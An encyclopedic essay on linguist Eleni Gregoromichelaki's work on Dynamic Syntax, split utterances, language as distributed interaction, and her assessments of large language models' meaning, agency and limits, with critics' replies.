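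In 2022 Mills, Gregoromichelaki, Howes and Maraev ran four experiments with a chat tool that secretly added or removed written laughter such as "haha" and "lol". They found no evidence that people who saw more laughter produced more of it, as they should if laughter is contagious. People who saw extra "lols" wrote "haha" less often, although they became more involved in the conversation and did better at the task. This suggests that even a response as automatic as laughter depends on more than copying.

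### Does a hearer need to know what the speaker intends?

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, communication depends on the hearer recognising what the speaker intends to get across. Massimo Poesio and Hannes Rieser built this idea into a detailed model of how people complete each other's sentences during a joint task. In their model, the hearer uses shared knowledge to infer the speaker's plan and then helps carry it out.

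In *Incrementality and intention-recognition in utterance processing* (2011), Gregoromichelaki, Kempson and colleagues question whether everyday conversation needs this much reasoning. Kempson and colleagues developed the argument in 2016 with examples in which the second speaker isn't trying to help. In one, a mother listing her son's jobs for the afternoon says "then wash the dishes and then", and he adds "you'll give me 10 pounds?" He understands her well enough to continue her sentence grammatically, but he isn't completing her plan. In another, A says "The doctor" and B asks "Chorlton?", seeking clarification before A has expressed a complete thought for B to recognise.

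Sometimes it helps to leave the intention unclear. In a recorded therapy session, the therapist says "Your sponsor before" and the client finishes with "was a woman". The therapist gets the information without openly asking a question. Small children can also finish another speaker's sentence. When a carer in a nursery group says "And your name is" to a child, the child may answer "Mary". Kempson and colleagues doubt that the child has to reason about the carer's intentions to give this answer.

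They do not deny that people think about each other's intentions, especially when a conversation goes wrong. In their 2017 paper they allow that mind-reading may be sufficient for successful communication but argue that it isn't necessary. The examples support this more limited claim, but they don't show that intentions play no part in ordinary completions. The person who offered "mattock" probably had some idea of what the other speaker wanted to do, since a partial tree that requires a noun does not specify which noun.

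### The critics and the reply

The 2016 article drew seven commentaries. Four appeared with it in *Theoretical Linguistics* 42(3-4), by Gregory Kobele, Kobele and Merchant, Merchant alone, and Rieser and Poesio. Three more followed in 2017, along with a reply by Kempson and colleagues, *Action-Based Grammar* (listed as "Action Grammar" in Gregoromichelaki's publication list). They say the commentators largely agreed that grammars should cover interaction but disagreed about how.

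Kobele defended the division between competence and performance. He suggested that an ordinary grammar could cover split utterances if a separate probabilistic model guessed what the first speaker was going to say. Kempson and colleagues reply that this might work for helpful completions, but not when the second speaker continues the sentence in a way the first did not intend. They also ask how his grammar could allow "Have you burnt / myself?", since no grammar of English sentences produces that string. This second objection is their strongest, because a more accurate probabilistic model would not make the string grammatical.

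Merchant and Kobele raised a problem with ellipsis in "The information could have been released but Gorbachov chose not to". The first half is passive, but the missing words are active ("release it"), so a hearer can't fill them in by repeating the earlier words. The reply is that Dynamic Syntax copies meaning rather than wording. In the meaning tree, the information is already the object of "release", even though it is the subject of the passive sentence.

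Merchant also objected that the theory is too flexible. Kempson and colleagues reply that the data are complicated, and ask what stops the several different mechanisms in his own account from producing unwanted fragments. The question is fair, but it does not answer his objection, because a theory that lets people continue an utterance from almost any point still has to explain which continuations they would reject.

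Rieser and Poesio doubted that split utterances and other kinds of ellipsis are one phenomenon. They also cited Petra Hendriks, who argues that speaking and understanding are radically different processes. In their reply, the authors "plead guilty" to looking for a single explanation, and attribute the differences between speaking and understanding to lower-level mechanisms. Cooper objected that the article left out the roles of speaker and hearer and the full model of context. The authors answer that they lacked space, and refer to the work on DS-TTR and feedback.

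Eshghi and Oliver Lemon, who were sympathetic to the approach, noted that the working version of Dynamic Syntax assumes that both speakers already have the same entries for words. Kempson and colleagues concede that this is far from explaining how children learn a grammar through conversation.

In 2017, Eshghi, Lemon and Igor Shalyminov published a test of a more modest kind of learning, in which a system based on DS-TTR learned from only five dialogues about restaurant bookings. It could process 74% of a standard set of such dialogues, and 65% after the researchers added hesitations and self-corrections. A memory network, a neural system of the time, performed poorly with those additions even after training on the full original set. The comparison predates today's large language models, so it is little guide to how the grammar would perform against them.

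## Language as interaction, and what she says about language models

Dynamic Syntax depends on rules that linguists write for each word. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, succeed without such rules. In their 2022 position paper *Language and Cognition as Distributed Process Interactions*, Gregoromichelaki, Eshghi and colleagues admit that this success is about the strongest possible evidence against the abstract grammars linguists have proposed. They argue that linguists and AI developers both mistakenly treat a language as a fixed system that a person or a machine learns once and then applies, whereas people keep adjusting their language every time they talk.

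Some of the group are now trying to combine Dynamic Syntax with the kind of word meanings LLMs use, long lists of numbers that a program calculates for each word from the words that appear near it. Gregoromichelaki still uses structured meanings, though. *Types and the Structure of Meaning* (Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, uses them to explain verbs like "believe" and "know" as well as words with several senses.

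### Words as opportunities

The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for an opportunity for action that a situation offers to someone able to take it. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a newborn baby, so the affordance depends on both the chair and the person. Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues apply the idea to words. When someone says "the doctor", a listener can nod, ask which doctor, or supply the next word, but only if they know English.

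Kempson and colleagues had already described words, word forms and syntax as affordances in 2019. They reject the common view that a speaker encodes a thought in words and a hearer decodes the same thought. In one of their examples, a two-year-old on his mother's bicycle waves at an empty mooring across a canal and says "Daddy!" His mother answers, "That's right dear, you were here yesterday with Daddy clearing out the boat." The boy is unlikely to have encoded all that in one word. His mother's reply also drew on his wave and the place.

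The formal grammar needed little change, because it already treated words as instructions for action and ranked the parser's possible next steps by probability. Gregoromichelaki and colleagues illustrate this with a parser about to process "John likes". It assigns a probability of 0.8 to splitting the proposition into a subject and a predicate, 0.15 to opening an unfixed node and 0.05 to starting a LINK. These steps are the affordances at that moment, and a grammar is a set of skills for choosing among them.

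A program can learn such skills by trial and error. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) cites a system by Eshghi, Howes and Gregoromichelaki as a precedent. The system was trained with a simulated conversation partner and learned which word to use at each point. Its reward depended on reaching the task's goal in a short dialogue.

### A chemistry lesson

If words are opportunities that arise between people, no one person has the whole language in their head. Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues call language "distributed", by which they mean that it is spread across the speakers, their surroundings and the customs of the occasion. Their main example is a recorded chemistry lesson from the British National Corpus.

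The tutor asks if the student can think of any catalysts, and the student suggests potassium permanganate. The tutor wants a different answer and starts to give it away with "Pla", then breaks off and says "a duck billed". The student says "Pardon?", hears the hint again and answers "Platypus". The tutor says the answer isn't platypus and sounds like a type of pen, and the student says "Platinum".

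Gregoromichelaki and colleagues accept that an observer could describe this as a tutor with an answer in mind and a student who eventually finds it, but they think people construct that kind of story afterwards. Neither person could have planned the exchange about the platypus in advance. The tutor invented each hint in response to the student's last failure, and the student's "Pardon?" was as useful as an answer because it showed that the hint hadn't worked. The lesson also limited what each of them could sensibly do, since the tutor's role was to ask and judge and the student's was to answer.

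They compare the student with a model responding to a prompt. In both cases someone else sets the goal, provides a context to complete and decides whether the result is acceptable. "A duck billed" even works like a text-prediction exercise, because the phrase has only one likely ending. However, the student is supposed to become more capable at chemistry, not just learn to associate the words "catalyst" and "platinum", and the word matters because of what a chemist can do with it.

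The comparison favors people less than it may seem to, because if a student can learn chemistry partly by completing phrases, completing phrases is not obviously inferior. For Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues, what matters is the larger activity around it and whether the learner changes as a result.

*Beyond Single-Mindedness* (2023), by Mark Dingemanse and 27 co-authors including Gregoromichelaki, makes a similar case for cognitive science as a whole. It argues that interaction is part of human thinking, and that researchers should therefore study minds in interaction instead of treating other people as a complication to exclude from experiments.

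### Process before things

This view of language is based on process metaphysics, which holds that change is basic and that stable things need explaining. A flame, for example, looks like a thing but lasts only while something keeps burning. Likewise, a word keeps a stable meaning only because people keep using it in similar ways.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, set out this philosophy in a commentary on Randall Beer and Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, who study thinking as a process that unfolds over time. They cite support from quantum physics, biology and mathematics. Those fields are remote from conversation, and the evidence from dialogue is more relevant. They also say that process metaphysics requires dynamic models of the mind, but that a researcher can use such models without accepting the metaphysics. A linguist could therefore adopt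 DS-TTR, the version of Dynamic Syntax that records who is speaking, without taking a position on quantum physics.

Much of the philosophy comes from the psychologist Mark Bickhard, but in the 2022 paper Gregoromichelaki and her colleagues disagree with his claim that an agent needs some kind of internal representation to detect its own errors. They think this gives too much weight to what happens inside one person's head. In their model, a single graph can cover the options open to both speakers, and one speaker's question can reveal the other's mistake.

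### Why language models work and where they fall short

Gregoromichelaki and Mills use this framework to explain LLMs. They begin with the symbol grounding problem, the question of how, or whether, a system's symbols must be linked to things in the world to mean anything. Following Rączaszek-Leonardi, they treat words as constraints on what people do next. For example, a shout of "Stop!" halts a pedestrian without standing for any object.

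Writing lasts longer than speech, so it can organise longer stretches of activity, such as a story, a genre or a style. A huge collection of texts therefore preserves a lot about how people use words and divide up the world. LLMs learn to predict the next piece of text, and an attention mechanism lets them relate words that are far apart. In the terms of the theory, they learn the affordances for continuing a text. The user's prompt and training on human feedback narrow the options further. On this account, LLMs succeed because the patterns in text are real patterns of human activity.

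Human beings learn while they act, and Beer argues that learning and acting are inseparable. Most AI systems do separate them. After training they are largely static, apart from temporary adaptation to the text in the current conversation. They don't work out meanings with their users, and they have no bodies through which to learn from the physical world. Users still expect human-like conversation, so they run into these shortcomings. The 2022 paper had given a similar list and added the lack of a system of values based on a moral framework. It also criticized ever larger models as environmentally unsustainable and too opaque for the public to trust.

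Language models can temporarily adapt to their users to a considerable degree. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares replies by people and by models. One of its measures is a score that falls as a reply reuses more of the other speaker's words. People scored 0.757. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.678 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 0.728 afterwards, so both versions reused more words than people did. The tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 0.760, about the same as people.

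However, copying is a poor measure of coordination. Kempson and colleagues point to evidence that people in ordinary conversation repeat each other's sentence structures less often than they would by chance. The chemistry student made progress by doing something different from the tutor at each step.

### Form without meaning?

Critics of LLMs often say that the models have learned the forms of language without the meanings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

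They illustrate the argument with a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it has no basis for useful advice.

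The argument is persuasive because it does not depend on how good the patterns are. Koller (2026) still holds that the way LLMs are trained cannot, even in principle, lead to human-level understanding, and points to their false statements and inconsistent knowledge.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills reply that the argument assumes form and meaning are separate to begin with. On their view, people directly perceive what an utterance does, and linguists abstract the "form" from it later, so there is no missing layer of meaning for a developer to add.

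They give several reasons for preferring their explanation. If LLMs had only form, their fluency would support the idea that syntax works independently of meaning, a view Gregoromichelaki has opposed throughout her career. They also find it implausible that LLMs merely simulate understanding, because the models pick up conceptual patterns and use them appropriately in tasks. And models that handle text, images and sound convert everything into one format, yet can apply what they learn in one medium to another without a separate step that attaches words to objects.

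These reasons vary in strength. The point about syntax shows only that Bender and Koller's explanation has a consequence that some linguists would dislike. The point about images doesn't refute their argument either, which concerned systems trained on text alone, and pictures are an obvious way to give a system access to things outside language. The evidence from performance is the most serious challenge. An octopus that gave consistently good advice about bears would be hard to dismiss, and the more often LLMs succeed on unfamiliar problems, the more Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning.

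Other researchers reject the definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from the training data or the design alone. Gregoromichelaki and Mills cite this work as an argument that the grounding problem may not need solving, but they locate meaning in interaction and would not expect to find it by examining internal states alone.

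Gregoromichelaki and Mills disagree for the same reason with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose theory of signs Rączaszek-Leonardi has adopted in more recent work. Deacon builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between icons, indices and symbols. Icons resemble what they stand for, as a portrait does; indices have a real connection to it, as smoke does to fire; and symbols, which include most words, depend on convention. In Deacon's theory, symbols develop out of icons and indices and must stay connected to them. Gregoromichelaki and Mills object that human interaction has no pure icons or indices for symbols to develop from. They also reject Peirce's division of a sign into a vehicle, an object and an interpretation, because it again separates form from meaning, and would keep only the sign and the response it invites.

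Without the object, it is harder to explain why a statement is false. "There is beer in the fridge" is false if the fridge is empty, whatever anyone does. Gregoromichelaki and Mills can answer that the statement leads a hearer to expect to find beer, and that the expectation fails. This answer works well here, but less well for claims that nobody will ever be able to check.

### Degrees of agency

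If meaning depends on taking part in an activity, an AI system that takes part has some share in that meaning. Gregoromichelaki and Mills therefore treat agency as a matter of degree. A system's agency depends on what people use it for, how much they intervene and what the other participants can do. The 2022 paper put LLMs low on this scale because human users set the goals and judge the results. An agent that books travel by itself would presumably rank higher than a program that completes a sentence, although neither paper offers a way to measure the difference.

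In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny more firmly that LLMs are autonomous agents. They hold that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, so they call an LLM a "library-that-talks". They still warn against dismissing LLMs as simple statistics, because that would hide the risks and benefits, and they expect people who work closely with LLMs to develop new forms of agency.

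The two positions are closer than they look. Gregoromichelaki and Mills do not claim that current LLMs are autonomous, and Barandiaran and Almendros agree that something important happens when a person and a model work together. They disagree mainly about whether agency has a minimum requirement. If agency is a scale with no minimum, a thermostat might have some. Gregoromichelaki and Mills seem willing to accept this, since they trace agency to basic physical processes.

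*Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) starts from almost the same view of language as Gregoromichelaki but reaches a more negative conclusion. Abeba Birhane, who also co-wrote *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, and Marek McGann argue that language is a practice, so no dataset could contain all of it. They name three features of human language that LLMs lack: a body, participation in shared activity, and precariousness, which means having something to lose. Their main example is "algospeak", the altered wording people use online to get past automated moderation. People who use it may lose an audience or an income if they get it wrong, and an LLM has nothing comparable at stake.

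Birhane and McGann agree with Bender and Koller on form and meaning, and think we can learn no more about human language from LLMs than about hummingbird flight from an Airbus. Gregoromichelaki disagrees on both points, and her EUTOPIA profile lists the significance of LLMs for theories of language and cognition among her current interests. Her account also explains the success of LLMs better. It is least equipped to handle precariousness, because it does little to explain why anything should matter to an artificial agent.

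Describing agency too generously also carries a practical risk. Dingemanse, in *What makes LLMs so irresistible?*, argues that the chat format leads users to see more agency and intelligence in LLMs than they have, and hides how much interpreting the users do themselves. In the chemistry lesson, that would be like crediting the student with all the tutor's hints.

### The predictions so far

Gregoromichelaki and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper that most researchers accepted that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns", and that progress towards natural conversation with machines had "plateaued". Both judgements were wrong, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after they presented the paper at a workshop. By 2025 Gregoromichelaki and Mills were describing GPT-4's answers as fluent and coherent, and acknowledged that the method behind it had worked, against everybody's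 expectations. Barandiaran and Almendros report that people can no longer tell general conversation with an LLM from conversation with a person.

The 2025 paper claimed more specifically that no substantial creativity or novelty was possible "under the current regime", meaning systems that stop learning after training and have no bodies, although it might be possible for AI in principle. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives faster algorithms for two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The exponent in the running time falls only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, but that is enough to refute two hypotheses that researchers had long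 used to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The proof is substantially novel by any ordinary standard, and it came from a system without a human-like body or upbringing. Gregoromichelaki and Mills could say they meant something narrower, such as finding new goals or new uses for things, since they refer at this point to work on how organisms do that. The proof doesn't test that narrower claim, because it answered a question people had already asked. But the claim in their paper is broader, and the proof shows that it is wrong.

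Their claim that models barely learn after training is harder to judge. A chatbot can save notes about a user and read them in a later conversation, so its behaviour towards that user can change while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Someone who thinks of learning as a change inside the model would not count this as learning. Gregoromichelaki and Mills have less reason to exclude it, because they believe that memory and thought extend beyond the individual, and a notebook is a standard example of this. Saved notes still fall short of the continuous learning they describe in people. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* proposes an artificial agent that would come closer, because its encounters with a person would change how it deals with that person later.

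### Explanations for patients and inferences from talk

Gregoromichelaki has also worked on more practical questions about AI. In *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations*, Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai study software that supports decisions about spinal surgery. Catharina Parai works in the orthopaedics department of Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. The software uses generalised linear models, which are simple statistical models that give each factor, such as a patient's age, its own weight in the prediction. Anyone can inspect the weights, so an explanation based on them can accurately describe how the model reached its result.

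Berman and colleagues argue that a list of weights isn't enough, because it may be accurate and still be unlike any explanation one person would give another. They therefore examined conversations between patients and doctors to find out what sort of explanation people need. The approach follows from Gregoromichelaki's general view that an explanation is something people do for each other, and that its success depends on what the listener can do with it.

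In 2024, Adam Ek and ten colleagues presented a dataset in Trento for inference, a standard task in language technology in which systems decide whether one statement follows from another. The dataset takes its inferences from natural dialogue, where the evidence for a conclusion may be spread over hesitations, corrections and several people's turns. Its title begins with an example of this difficulty, "I hea- umm think that's what they say".

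Her current work continues the theme of the chemistry lesson. *CLASP Annual Report 2025* (Loáiciga, 2026) lists her among the researchers on Howes's project, funded by the European Research Council, about how people manage mismatches in dialogue. The University of Gothenburg lists no 2026 publications by her, and none of the recent titles on her page is about AI risk or governance.
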